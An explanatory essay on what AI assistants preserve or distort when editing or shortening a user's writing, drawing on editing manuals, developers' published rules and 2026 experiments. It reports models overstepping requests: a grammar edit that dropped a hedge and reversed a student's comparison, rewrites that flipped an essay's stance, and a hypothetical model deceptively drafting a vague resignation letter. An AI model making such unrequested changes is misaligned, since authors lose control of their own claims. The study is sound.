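# What an AI assistant should preserve when it edits or shortens a user's own writing

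## What an editing request covers and what a text can lose

People often use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to edit emails, essays, complaints, reports and other things they have written. These chatbots run on language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more text. Preservation here means keeping what the author meant to say and, where it matters to the author, how they said it.

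*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans. Writing accounted for 24% of use in July 2025 and about 40% of work-related messages. About two-thirds of the writing messages asked the model to modify text the user had supplied. That share includes critique, translation and summary, so editing in the narrow sense makes up less of it. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), ChatGPT had more than a billion users by August 2026, and writing was still among its leading uses.

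A model's ability to edit comes from two stages of training, which Chatterji and colleagues describe. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In the second, post-training, developers train it to give good responses. They may have it imitate ideal answers to sample requests, or reward it for answers that a second model, trained to grade quality, scores highly. Some developers also publish rules on how their models should treat a user's text. When someone asks for an edit, the model receives the draft and the request together and usually writes out a whole new text, so it keeps a sentence only by producing it again. A word processor leaves the rest of a draft unchanged when someone edits one part, but a chatbot may not, unless the surrounding software asks it for a list of changes instead of a full text.

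### What each kind of request permits

A request to fix the grammar permits the least change. It covers errors such as spelling, punctuation and agreement, and it calls for a minimal edit, which corrects what is clearly wrong and leaves everything else as written. Proofreading was the most common revision request in *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025), though some students asked for a change of style, a shorter text or better quality overall. A correction takes up about as much space as the error did, so the assistant doesn't have to cut one claim (one statement the text commits its author to) to make room for another. Occasionally a correction requires a guess about meaning. "We didn't see no change on the east ward" could mean that there was a change or that there wasn't, and only the author knows which.

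"Improve this" is harder to interpret because it allows changes to the wording and the order of sentences, and perhaps to the argument, and people seldom say what they would count as better. Even the students who wanted feedback on their content mostly gave ChatGPT the assignment without specifying criteria. Researchers sometimes state the limit in the request. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) gave models the same 300 personal stories with three instructions: to improve the story while preserving its meaning, to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, or simply to rewrite it. When the author sets no limit, it is safer to read "improve" as permission to change the expression but not the claims, since an author who wanted a different argument would have had reason to say so.

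A request to rewrite a text allows every sentence to change, but not what the sentences say. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which sorts students' messages to ChatGPT by type, defines rewording as recasting a passage in a different register, tone or length "while preserving meaning". One student wanted a rewording that added what a sum of $11,000 had paid for. That request allows the editor to add this information, but no other new content. Likewise, an author who asks for a formal version to send to a regulator has agreed to lose the contractions and jokes, and an editor who kept them would be doing the job badly. Over-editing, which research on grammar correction calls over-correction, means changing parts of a text that the request did not cover, so the same change can be over-editing under one request and good work under another.

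A study's description of an editing request does not always match the prompt the model received. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, describe one of their five requests as minimal edits that make only necessary corrections. But the prompt in their appendix told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. The grammar prompt in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) asked for the best syntax and grammar "and other revisions that are necessary", which arguably includes restyling sentences.

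Shortening to a given length differs from all of these because, past a certain point, the editor must choose what to drop. The first cuts can remove padding without losing meaning, as when "due to the fact that" becomes "because". Each further cut removes a claim or something attached to one, such as a hedge (a word or phrase that limits how sure the author claims to be). Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, used length limits to study what models treat as important. They had 13 models summarize scientific texts and meeting transcripts in 10 to 200 words, then checked which questions each summary could still answer. In summaries of clinical trial reports, the condition under treatment survived even at ten words. The study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared only at 100 words or more, though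 readers need both to judge how far to trust a finding. The models' choices matched experts' ratings of importance only weakly.

These were models of the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 generation. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, found a similar effect in eight models, including newer ones. The models answered contested questions under word limits, and they gave fewer of the standard arguments for and against as the limit got tighter. Neither study had a model shorten a user's own draft.

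### The parts of a text at risk

The table lists eight things an edit can damage while leaving the text correct and readable. All the lines are invented.

| Part of the text | Draft | After a damaging edit |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | We should not renew the contract. | There are several points to weigh before we renew the contract. |
| Stance (the side the author takes, and how firmly) | The new timetable is a serious mistake. | The new timetable has some drawbacks. |
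| Hedge | The dye probably caused the rash. | The dye caused the rash. |
| Scope (the people, places, times or cases a claim covers) | Nurses on the two night wards skip their breaks. | Nurses skip their breaks. |
| Dissenting claim (one that goes against what the readers or the author's group believe) | To parents who want phones banned: my son is safer with his. | Parents hold a range of views on phones. |
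| Unusual reason | Keep the old stove, because the cat sleeps behind it. | Keep the old stove, because it is reliable. |
| Personal evidence | I've lost two tomato crops to that compost. | The compost can affect crop yields. |
| Voice | Look, I'm no accountant, but this doesn't add up. | The figures appear to be inconsistent. |

Whether a claim dissents depends on who is reading. A claim can dissent from its readers' views without being a minority view, which is a position held by few of the people who have a view on the question. For example, a doctor who tells a group opposed to vaccination that a vaccine is safe dissents from the audience while holding the majority view.

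Voice is the recurring choices of words, sentence forms and self-reference that mark a text as one person's. It is harder to identify precisely than the other things a text can lose. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen measures it through 13 countable features, including contractions, first-person pronouns, dashes and function words (small grammatical words such as "the" and "of"). These features are established markers of style, but they don't define voice. Voice also overlaps with content. The rewritten stories in the study had fewer words such as "because" and more abstract language, so reasons the narrators had spelled out became general interpretation.

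### Four kinds of damage

Omission removes a claim, and someone who reads only the edited text can't tell it was ever there. Weakening makes a claim vaguer, narrower or less firm, while strengthening makes it firmer or broader. Replacement substitutes a different claim, sometimes the opposite one. The kind of damage depends on how the claim changes, so deleting "probably" counts as strengthening even though it removes a word.

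An edit can also keep an idea but no longer present it as the author's claim. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan count an argument as present only when a response asserts it, and they separately record arguments that a response raises in order to reject. The same distinction applies to edits. If an assistant changes "we should wait" to "some may prefer to wait, but the case for acting is strong", the text still mentions waiting but no longer recommends it.

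Abdulhai and colleagues print a real edit of a student's sentence about self-driving cars. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". Asked for a grammar edit, a Claude Haiku model returned a sentence in which "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and America "is not ready". Dropping "perhaps" made the conclusion stronger, and the edit reversed the comparison, so the student's reason now undermines that conclusion. The edit also added a new point about production costs. In some runs the model also received an expert's comments on the draft, which might explain the new point but hardly the reversed comparison.

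### A worked example

The following memo is invented. Its author works for a housing association, and her colleagues want to replace the telephone line for tenants' repair requests with a web form.

> I'm against closing the repairs phone line. I accept that the web form would save about £900 a month. But repeat visits probably went up in the trial. It ran for two weeks and covered 31 jobs, so I can't be sure. My odder reason is that people ramble on the phone, and that's how we hear about faults they hadn't thought to report. In March a man rang me about a cupboard hinge and, ten minutes in, mentioned that he could smell gas. If we need the money, let's shut the line at four instead of six.

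The memo has 100 words and six claims:

1. The phone line should stay open, which is the dissenting conclusion.
2. The web form would save about £900 a month.
3. Repeat visits probably rose in the trial, with a hedge that rests on the small number of jobs.
4. Rambling callers reveal faults they had not thought to report, which is the unusual reason.
5. A man who rang her about a hinge turned out to smell gas.
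6. Shorter hours would be a better way to save money.

She asks for 40 words. Here is a fluent answer of exactly that length.

> Moving repairs reporting to the web form would save about £900 a month. The trial showed an increase in repeat visits, and phone calls can reveal additional issues. Keeping shorter phone hours during the transition would help our tenants adjust.

Each sentence in the edit is based on something in the memo, but a colleague who read only this version would think she supported the plan. The edit leaves out her conclusion and the man who smelled gas. It opens with her concession about the savings instead of her objection. "The trial showed an increase" is stronger than what she wrote, because the edit cut "probably" and the 31 jobs. "Additional issues" weakens her specific point about faults that nobody thinks to report. The most damaging change is in the last sentence,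 which turns shorter hours from her alternative to closing the line into a step toward closing it.

A second version has 40 words too.

> I'm against closing the repairs phone line, though that would save about £900 a month. Repeat visits probably rose in the trial, but it covered only 31 jobs. People ramble. A man who rang me about a hinge mentioned he could smell gas.

This version keeps both the dissent and the hedge, so the word limit did not force the first version to drop them. But it omits the proposal for shorter hours and leaves the reader to work out from the gas call why rambling is useful. The writer might prefer to cut the anecdote and keep the proposal, the only part of the memo her colleagues could act on immediately. An editor cannot know from the text alone which she would prefer, but can tell her what was cut.

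### Why edits may drift toward the usual

One hypothesis is that such losses come from the two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word, and so learns what people most often write. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that its output therefore favours common wording and common ideas. In the second, developers use people's ratings of answers to teach the model what a good answer is. This may add to the effect, because people may tend to give higher marks to text that feels familiar and reads easily. The raters are also not the author, and Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training for general approval, without a way to follow one person's preferences, may favour text that most people find convincing. If all this is right, the model could replace an odd reason or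 an awkward "probably" with something smoother even though nothing in its training opposes the author's view.

Some evidence supports the part about ratings. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt, matched on their correctness ratings. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful when a model that had only been pre-trained gave its wording a higher probability. The paper also derives how this preference would affect training. Among equally good answers, each one's new probability is proportional to its old probability raised to the power 1 + α/β, where α is the strength of the raters' preference for familiar wording and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If α and β were equal, the power would be 2, and a wording three times as likely as another would become nine times as likely.

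Direct tests of training as a cause complicate this. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two small open model families through their training and had the model from each stage write short stories. Measured by an outside model, nearly all the gain in predictability came when the models learned to imitate example answers, and the later stage of training on preferences added nothing. Measured by each family's own final model, however, the stories kept becoming more familiar in that later stage. Editing also differs from writing a story from scratch, because an editing model works from the author's draft. The draft makes the author's unusual words more likely, which works against any pull toward more usual ones.

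## What editors' and AI developers' rules say should be preserved

Professional editors had rules about how far they could change another person's text long before people used chatbots for editing. AI developers have since published their own rules, which are much shorter and mostly concern changes the user did not ask for.

### What human editors may change

Copyeditors correct finished manuscripts before publication. *The Copyeditor's Handbook* (2019), a widely used American manual by Amy Einsohn and Marilyn Schwartz, allows them to smooth awkward passages with simple revisions but not to rewrite the author's prose line by line. The author can check a small change quickly, and it is less likely to alter a meaning the copyeditor has misunderstood.

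The amount of editing depends on the job. Einsohn and Schwartz distinguish light, medium and heavy copyediting. In a light edit, the copyeditor corrects indisputable errors and points out badly convoluted paragraphs without revising them. In a heavy edit, the copyeditor rewrites wordy passages and corrects wrong facts. For technical reports at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Robert Van Buren and Mary Fran Buehler's *The Levels of Edit* (second edition, 1980) combines nine types of edit into five levels, and only the fullest level includes work on the substance of the report. A client and an editor can use either scale to agree on a level before work starts, but a user who pastes a draft into a chatbot and types "fix this" hasn't agreed on one.

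An editor who is unsure about something can send the author a query, which is a question or note such as "The fire is in 1987 here but 1978 on page 9. Which is right?", instead of silently changing the text. Even in a light edit, Einsohn and Schwartz expect the copyeditor to query statements that look wrong. Queries take up the author's time, so a sensible editor saves them for changes that could affect meaning and corrects plain spelling mistakes without asking. Many editors also track their changes so that the author can see and reverse those made without a query. A chatbot that returns a clean new text provides neither queries nor tracked changes unless the user asks for them.

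Editors of student theses work under tighter limits. Guidelines on research theses from the Institute of Professional Editors, the Australian professional body, restrict them to copyediting and proofreading. They may point out a structural problem, but the student has to fix it. The student must also acknowledge the editor in the thesis. These limits protect the examiners, who need to know what the student can do, so an editor who supplies a better argument breaks the rules even if the student consents.

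Authors also have some legal protection. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets an author object to any "distortion, mutilation or other modification" of a work that would harm the author's honour or reputation. The author keeps this right, called the moral right of integrity, even after selling the copyright. National laws apply it unevenly. The 1990 US statute on moral rights, for instance, covers some visual art but no writing.

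The Berne right has little direct use against a chatbot's edit. An author who asks for the edit, reads it and sends it out has normally accepted it, and few courts would find that deleting a "probably" harmed the author's reputation. The reasoning behind the right is still relevant, because readers hold the named author responsible for the text, whoever changed it.

### OpenAI's rule on unrequested changes

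OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 27, 2025 version, its main rule on editing appears under the heading "Avoid overstepping" (OpenAI, 2025). When someone asks the model to transform a text, for example by translating it, annotating it or changing its format, the model "should not change any aspects of the text" beyond those the user or developer asked it to change. In a conversation, it may tell the user that other changes are warranted. When a program will process the output, the model should make the requested change without comment.

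In both of OpenAI's examples, someone asks the model to add type labels to a short piece of code that finds the smallest number in a list. The code has a bug that makes it start its search from zero, so it wrongly returns zero whenever all the numbers are positive. The model should leave the bug alone in both cases. In the chat version, it also points out the bug and suggests a fix, which amounts to an author query. It does change 0 to 0.0, because the new labels require it. For prose, this suggests that a request also covers any other changes it makes necessary. An editor asked to change "the nurse" to "the nurses" may also change "skips" to "skip".

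The rule works well for a request to correct grammar but is less useful for an open request such as "improve this". OpenAI's list of tasks doesn't explicitly include correcting or shortening, though it ends in "etc."

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, and this rule is a user-level default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override such a default, whereas context alone can override a weaker guideline on tone or style. A user can override the rule by writing "change whatever you like", but the model should not infer that permission just because the draft is blunt and the recipient is a manager.

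Other rules in the October 2025 version could damage a user's draft if a model applied them to it. OpenAI asks the model to make sure its factual claims are correct, and ranks a confident right answer above a hedged one. It also tells the model to omit inessential details it is unsure of. These rules are sensible when a model is answering a question, but if it deletes "probably" from a user's text, the text will overstate how sure the author is, even if the model knows more about the subject than she does.

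OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, so the wording above dates from a year earlier. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgment where instructions do not explicitly cover a situation. The new version rests on five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model should work out what people actually want instead of following their instructions word for word. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

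Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI now wants the model's style to depend more on the user's preferences. The model should not treat a request made in one setting as a lasting preference unless the user asks it to. So a man who wanted formal English in a letter to his bank has not asked for it in his father's eulogy. The model also should not use what it remembers about a user merely because it can. In one of OpenAI's examples, a woman has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must leave this out of a message it drafts to her colleagues. The same caution applies when it edits a message she wrote herself.

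The value OpenAI calls care may also cover human editors' norms. It includes following relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and asking the writer about a doubtful passage is arguably one of them.

### Anthropic's appeal to judgment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies less on rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer to cultivate good values and judgment, and to explain any rules they do set. They distinguish a user's immediate desires (what the user wants from this exchange) from the final goals behind the request. They say Claude should interpret the immediate request neither too literally nor too liberally. In one of their examples, a user who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want radical changes, so substantive edits to the content would interpret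 the request too liberally.

To serve a user's final goals, Claude may need to look beyond the request. Someone who asks for help with one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. OpenAI's example of the faulty function leads to much the same behaviour.

The two approaches differ more when a request is vague. A flat ban is easy to check, because a model that was asked only to correct spelling and moved the conclusion has broken the rule. A model using judgment can handle "make this work better for my boss", but a user and a developer could disagree about whether a particular change was substantive. Askell and Carlsmith accept that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but they worry that following a narrow rule in the wrong situation could teach a model something bad about itself.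 In their example, a model trained always to recommend professional help might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. By the same reasoning, a model trained never to touch anything outside the request might learn not to mention problems either.

Neither company guarantees the behaviour it describes. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target that is usually up to three months ahead of its models, and Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of the constitution. Measuring how closely models follow these documents requires separate tests.

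Google's principles for its Gemini app include following users' directions within certain limits, which is too general to settle whether an editor may drop a hedge. Constantin notes that Microsoft also published a rulebook in September 2026.

### Change only what was asked

The argument for this position is that the author knows things the editor does not. OpenAI observes that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or how the user will use the answer. The employee who wrote the memo about the repairs phone line, for example, has met her colleagues and may know that one of them distrusts the trial, or that another took the call about the gas. If the editor leaves a fault in place, the author can still find it, but an unrequested change is harder to spot because she thinks she already knows what the text says.

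A strict editor asked to correct the memo's grammar would return it unchanged, because it has no errors. That is the right result, though a chatbot that returned her text unchanged might seem to have done nothing.

The main objection is that people often don't know what to ask for. A student who asks for a proofread of an essay that contradicts itself would surely want to hear about the contradiction. A strict editor can answer that editors may mention the contradiction but may not silently fix it. That works in a conversation, but a "fix" button that returns only corrected text can't mention anything, so under OpenAI's rule the contradiction stays and the student isn't told.

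### Serve the author's purpose

People write memos to get something done. If the phone line closes, this memo's author will have gained little from an edit that preserved her punctuation. Substantive editors and speechwriters make large changes for this reason, and their clients thank them for it. Anthropic's attention to final goals partly supports this position, as does OpenAI's newer emphasis on what people want.

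An editor who applied this position to the memo might make it quite forceful by opening with the man who smelled gas, removing the £900 saving and dropping the admission that the trial was small. But the author may also have wanted to be honest with people she will go on working with, since she volunteered the saving and wrote "I can't be sure". Another editor could decide that good relations were her real aim and soften the conclusion. Both edits serve a purpose she might have, but one makes the memo more forceful and the other makes it less so. Applying the position well therefore depends on knowing the author, and a model usually has to learn about her from a few lines of text.

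A book's success with readers doesn't settle whether its editor was right to change it. Gordon Lish, Raymond Carver's editor, cut more than half the words from the stories that became *What We Talk About When We Talk About Love* (1981). In July 1980 Carver wrote to Lish asking him to stop the book, then let it go ahead within days. Critics admired it, and it made Carver's name as a minimalist. But his letter, and the fuller versions of some of the stories that he later published, are evidence against the edit.

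Defenders of large changes can answer that an editor should propose them openly. OpenAI gives a roughly similar example, in which a user wants a resignation letter for the next day and the model knows from earlier conversations that he is saving for a home. In the response OpenAI approves of, the model points out the conflict between resigning and saving before it drafts anything, and leaves the decision to him. A model that quietly wrote a letter too vague to count as a resignation would serve the same long-term goal by deceiving him.

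### Correct what is false or harmful

An edit also affects the text's readers, who have not agreed to be misled. Suppose a volunteer asks an assistant to tidy a first-aid leaflet that gives the wrong dose of a medicine for children. If the assistant improves the layout and leaves the dose alone, it helps make a dangerous leaflet more convincing. Human editing practice gives some support for addressing such errors, since a heavy copyedit includes correcting facts.

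But silently correcting the dose is a poor remedy even here, because the volunteer would be vouching for a figure she never checked. She would also still believe the wrong dose and might repeat it to a parent. Telling her about the error protects both the leaflet's readers and the parent. If she insists on the wrong figure, the assistant can openly decline to continue, which leaves her words unchanged and lets her know where it stands.

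Most cases are less clear than a wrong dose. The assistant's information may be out of date, and it may mistake a dissenting claim for an error because it has learned mostly from what other people write. An editor like this might delete the memo's claim about repeat visits because 31 jobs prove very little, but the author has already told her readers that, and they can judge the claim for themselves. If she had also uploaded a trial report that put the saving at £600 a month, the assistant should ask about the difference, because she might have a newer figure.

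OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep their models' disagreements out of users' texts. If a user insists that the Earth is flat, OpenAI recommends that the model mention the scientific consensus and say that it isn't there to persuade anyone. OpenAI also considers it a violation if a model makes a user justify a tobacco company ethically before it will write the company's business plan. Anthropic's honesty standards apply to Claude's sincere assertions, which don't include a persuasive essay that a user requested. By the same logic, an assistant that corrects the spelling in an opinion piece isn't endorsing the opinion. Both companies do, however, set hard limits to prevent serious harm, and these still apply when a user asks only for an edit.

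Much of the disagreement between these positions can be resolved if an editor edits the text and comments on it separately. The edits can stay within what the author asked for, and notes can point out a weak argument or a doubtful fact. If the software doesn't allow notes, leaving the author's claims alone is the safer default, because she can still see what she wrote. Few people will read twenty notes on a short email, so the editor has to choose which ones matter.

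### Four readings of what the author intended

Authorial intent, or what the author wanted the text to say and do, seems to offer a common standard for these rules. But philosophers of literature and scholars who edit historical texts have found that the term can refer to several different things.

"Meaning" can refer to what the author had in mind while writing. E. D. Hirsch defended a view of this kind in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967), arguing that a text means what its author meant by its words. W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley had argued in "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946) that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a literary work. Their point about availability has less force for a memo whose author is present, because an assistant can ask her what she meant.

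It can also mean what an informed reader would infer. Jerrold Levinson argued in the 1990s that a literary work means what a suitable audience would most reasonably take its author to have meant, given the text and its public context. An assistant that has only the draft must start this way. The method fails when the author has chosen the wrong word, because a reasonable inference may still miss what she meant.

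An assistant could also try to make the revisions the author would have made with more time or better information. Textual scholars consider such revisions when they edit a dead writer's work. G. Thomas Tanselle, in "The Editorial Problem of Final Authorial Intention" (1976), distinguished revisions that improve a work as its author conceived it from revisions that give it a different purpose or character. An assistant can predict the first kind more reliably. The memo's author would almost certainly fix a misspelled "Wednesday", but no one can tell whether she would drop her objection after talking with the finance department. An editor who imagines enough new information can justify nearly any change.

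A final reading is that an edit should preserve what the author endorses after seeing the change. This reading recognizes that people learn what they think by looking at alternatives, and it leaves the decision to the person who will answer for the text. But approval depends on what the author notices, and someone who skims a smooth new version and clicks "accept" may not have noticed that a hedge is missing. Authors can also change their minds after approving an edit, as Carver did.

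An invented letter to a local newspaper shows how the four can come apart:

> The street market blocks the pavement, but it has brought people back to the square. The council should sanction it.

"Sanction" can mean approve or penalize. The writer had penalties in mind, but an informed reader would probably think she wants the market approved, because the praise comes just before the demand. She also doesn't know that the stallholders cleared the pavement last week. If she had known, she would have dropped the demand. Suppose an editor correctly guesses what she had in mind and changes the last sentence to "The council should fine it." She finds this harsher than she wants and asks for "The council should give it a warning."

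The four readings therefore support a fine, an approval, no demand at all and a warning. An assistant that silently picks one could make the writer argue for the side she opposes in a local dispute. Asking her one question, "Do you want the council to approve the market or penalize it?", would reveal what she meant. If the assistant also knew about the cleared pavement, it could mention that and let her decide what to do.

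OpenAI's October 2026 version, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, allows the model to help a user reflect, for example on whether he will regret sending an angry email. But the model should not treat its prediction of what he might eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made". For editing, this means a good guess about what an author would have revised does not count as her approval.

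### What a ban leaves open when a text must shrink

A user who asks for a shorter text allows cuts but doesn't say which ones. The memo is an example of this problem. The table shortens each of the memo's six claims but keeps the hedge.

| Claim | Words |
|---|---|
| Keep the repairs phone line open. | 6 |
| The web form would save about £900 a month. | 9 |
| Repeat visits probably rose in the trial, but it covered only 31 jobs. | 13 |
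| Rambling callers reveal faults they hadn't thought to report. | 9 |
| One man rang about a hinge, then mentioned smelling gas. | 10 |
| If we need savings, close at four instead of six. | 10 |

The six claims total 57 words, and the author wants 40. Removing the longest still leaves 44, so at least two must be cut. If the conclusion stays, any two of the other five can be cut, giving ten possible versions. All ten contain only claims she made and omit only as much as the limit requires, so a ban on unrequested changes gives an editor no reason to prefer one.

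An editor shortening a text to a word limit has to choose the claims with the highest total value to the author that fit within the limit. The editor can easily count the words each claim takes up, but doesn't know how much the author values each one, and can't learn this from any rule about staying within the request.

The word limit also gives an editor a reason to cut hedges. Deleting "probably" and "but it covered only 31 jobs" saves seven words, so the editor can reach exactly 40 by dropping only one of the ten-word claims, and five claims survive instead of four. The edited version then reports the rise in repeat visits as a fact, yet it looks more complete, and anyone who only counted the surviving topics would score it higher. An editor can avoid this by keeping or cutting a claim and its hedge together.

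The older distinctions don't provide an order of priority either. W. W. Greg's "The Rationale of Copy-Text" (1950) separates wording that affects the author's meaning from matters such as spelling and punctuation. This distinction is a useful guide to what a proofreader may change, but it doesn't help an editor choose between two claims.

### A sketch of an ordered rule

The following order combines the editing norms and developers' rules described above. It is a proposal for cases where the author has specified little besides a length, and an editor would apply the steps in order, starting with the first.

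1. Follow anything the author has asked to keep or cut.
2. Keep the author's conclusion, on the same side and as firm as it was.
3. Keep each hedge and each limit of scope with its claim. If the qualified claim doesn't fit, cut the whole claim.
4. Among the other claims, keep those the conclusion depends on most, and then those the readers could not supply for themselves.
5. Use the author's own words wherever they fit.
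6. Tell the author which claims are gone, and ask when the choice between two cuts was close.

On the memo, the second step protects her opposition to closing the line. The fourth favours her point about rambling callers, which is her main reason, and the call about the gas, which her colleagues may never have heard of. It also favours the shorter hours, since that proposal is hers. The £900 saving is a good candidate to go because her colleagues are the ones proposing the web form and presumably know what it would save. The trial result is the longest claim and, by her own account, an uncertain one. This version has 40 words:

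> I'm against closing the repairs phone line. People ramble, and that's how we hear about faults they hadn't thought to report. A man rang about a hinge, then mentioned smelling gas. If we need the money, let's shut at four.

The assistant would add, outside the 40 words, that it had left out the £900 saving and the trial result.

She could reasonably object that her concession about the money showed she had considered the other side, and that the memo may look one-sided without it. The memo would still be within the limit if the saving replaced the man with the hinge. The fourth step is the weakest part of the rule because it relies on a guess about what her readers know and what she values.

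The order would also need to change for other kinds of writing. In a summary of a drug trial, the number of patients should rank above a memorable story about one of them. In a complaint to a landlord, the date the tenant first reported the leak may matter more than any argument. The sixth step helps in all these cases because it lets the author correct a bad guess. If software returned only the shortened text, she would have to compare the two versions line by line to find what was missing.

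## Editing experiments on claims and stance

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether models keep an author's claims when editing. In one, models revised student essays for and against self-driving cars. In the other, they improved short social media posts on topics such as abortion and climate change. In both, models clearly changed what some authors argued, but neither experiment measured how often a plain request to correct grammar reverses a conclusion.

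### Student essays on self-driving cars

The essays come from a public collection called ArgRewrite-v2. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each drafted an opinion piece for a local newspaper. An expert commented on every draft, and the students then revised their work. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model. The students' revisions served as a human revision baseline for judging the models' edits.

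Each model was given five instructions: general, minimal, grammar, completion and expansion. Completion and expansion require new material, so large changes there show little about how well a model preserves the original. The general prompt was just to revise the essay, and the "minimal" prompt was the rewrite request described earlier.

To measure changes in meaning, the researchers computed an embedding of each text, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They then reduced the lists to two dimensions and mapped each essay as a point and each revision as an arrow. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for the models' revisions were longer and mostly pointed the same way, into an area where no student's essay lay. GPT-5 mini moved the essays furthest and Claude Haiku moved them least. The models clearly made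 the essays more alike, but embeddings also reflect style, so the map can't show whether a revision kept an essay's conclusion.

Another measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares vocabulary. Let P and Q be the proportions of each word in the draft and the revision, and let M be the average of the two. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL(P‖M) is the sum, over all words w, of P(w) × log₂(P(w)/M(w)). The result is 0 when both texts use the same words in the same proportions and 1 when they share no words. If words making up a quarter of a draft disappeared completely, new words took their place and everything else stayed, the divergence would be 0.25.

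The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476 and many of GPT-5 mini's scored above 0.7. The charts label the averages "distances", so the scores may be Jensen–Shannon distances, which are the square roots of the divergences. In that case, 0.476 corresponds to replacing about 23% of the words instead of 48%, and the students' range corresponds to 4% to 9%. Under either interpretation, the models replaced much more of the vocabulary than the students did.

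The minimal edits were sizable. With the expert's comments, they averaged 0.570 for Claude Haiku, 0.576 for Gemini and 0.616 for GPT-5 mini, so Claude Haiku replaced more vocabulary under the minimal prompt than under the general one. Minimal edits also raised the share of adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, while the students typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%. These figures show what models do when asked for a rewrite and shouldn't count as evidence that models ignore a request to change as little as possible.

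Word counts can also miss the most serious changes. "The perks do not outweigh the cons" and "The cons do not outweigh the perks" contain the same words, so their divergence is zero. Claude Haiku reversed a student's comparison much like this in the grammar edit described earlier.

### What the expert's comments changed

The grammar instruction should be the best test of over-editing, but in the main experiment the models also received the expert's comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A model told to revise for grammar had conflicting instructions when the expert also asked for better evidence.

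Abdulhai and colleagues also ran the edits without the comments and report the results in an appendix. Grammar edits then moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 on one embedding map, depending on the model. With the comments, Gemini's edits moved the essays by 0.033 and GPT-5 mini's by 0.042, about three times as far, so most of the movement under the grammar instruction seems to come from the comments. The comments made less difference to minimal edits. On a map that used another embedding model, GPT-5 mini's shift rose from 0.240 without the comments to 0.294 with them, while Gemini's fell from 0.347 to 0.312. Scores from the two maps aren't comparable.

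The printed sample essays support this explanation. One student's draft warned that hackers could cause accidents, and the student's revision added examples, such as giving a car wrong directions. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit of the same draft also added to the warning, saying that hackers could "disable safety features". Another student added a passage about why people might oppose the technology, and the model's grammar edit of that draft added worries about software failures, hacking and lost driving jobs. The expert had probably asked for both additions. A careful human editor would have asked whether to follow the expert's comments or only correct the grammar, but a model that acted on the comments was not simply ignoring the author.

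A stricter prompt produced much smaller changes in a different experiment. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) had three small open-weight models edit short messages. When the prompt told them to correct grammar, spelling and punctuation and change nothing else, the models changed or removed only 3% to 6% of the original tokens (words or pieces of words). When it asked them to polish a message and keep its meaning, the figure was 10% for Qwen3-14B and 36% for Llama 3.1 8B.

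A low percentage doesn't guarantee that the claims survived, since deleting one "not" can reverse a sentence. A polished message can also keep its topic but lose a claim. In one of Chen and Chen's examples, the writer predicted that "some drunk moron will start another one soon". Llama turned this into a prediction that another incident was only a matter of time, which removed the writer's claim about who would be to blame along with the insult. Classifiers could identify the topic and positive or negative sentiment of the test messages almost as well after Llama's polishing as before it, so those measures would not reveal such a loss.

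### Which way the conclusions moved

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the models shifted essays toward support for self-driving cars, and that even grammar edits often changed a student's conclusion. They give examples of both but don't say how many of the 86 conclusions changed sides. The embedding map shows that the models moved essays in a common direction, but not that this direction corresponds to support.

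In the strongest example, a student's draft opened with a car accident that had badly injured a group of friends. The draft weighed both sides and ended with the student "wary of the notion of automatic cars" and unwilling to buy one. After reading the expert's comments, the student added a firm thesis that "we should not popularize self-driven cars". GPT-5 mini's general revision took the opposite position and included the statement "I support the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology", though it kept the refusal to buy a self-driving car. The student's own revision is an especially useful baseline here because it shows which way the student wanted to take the argument.

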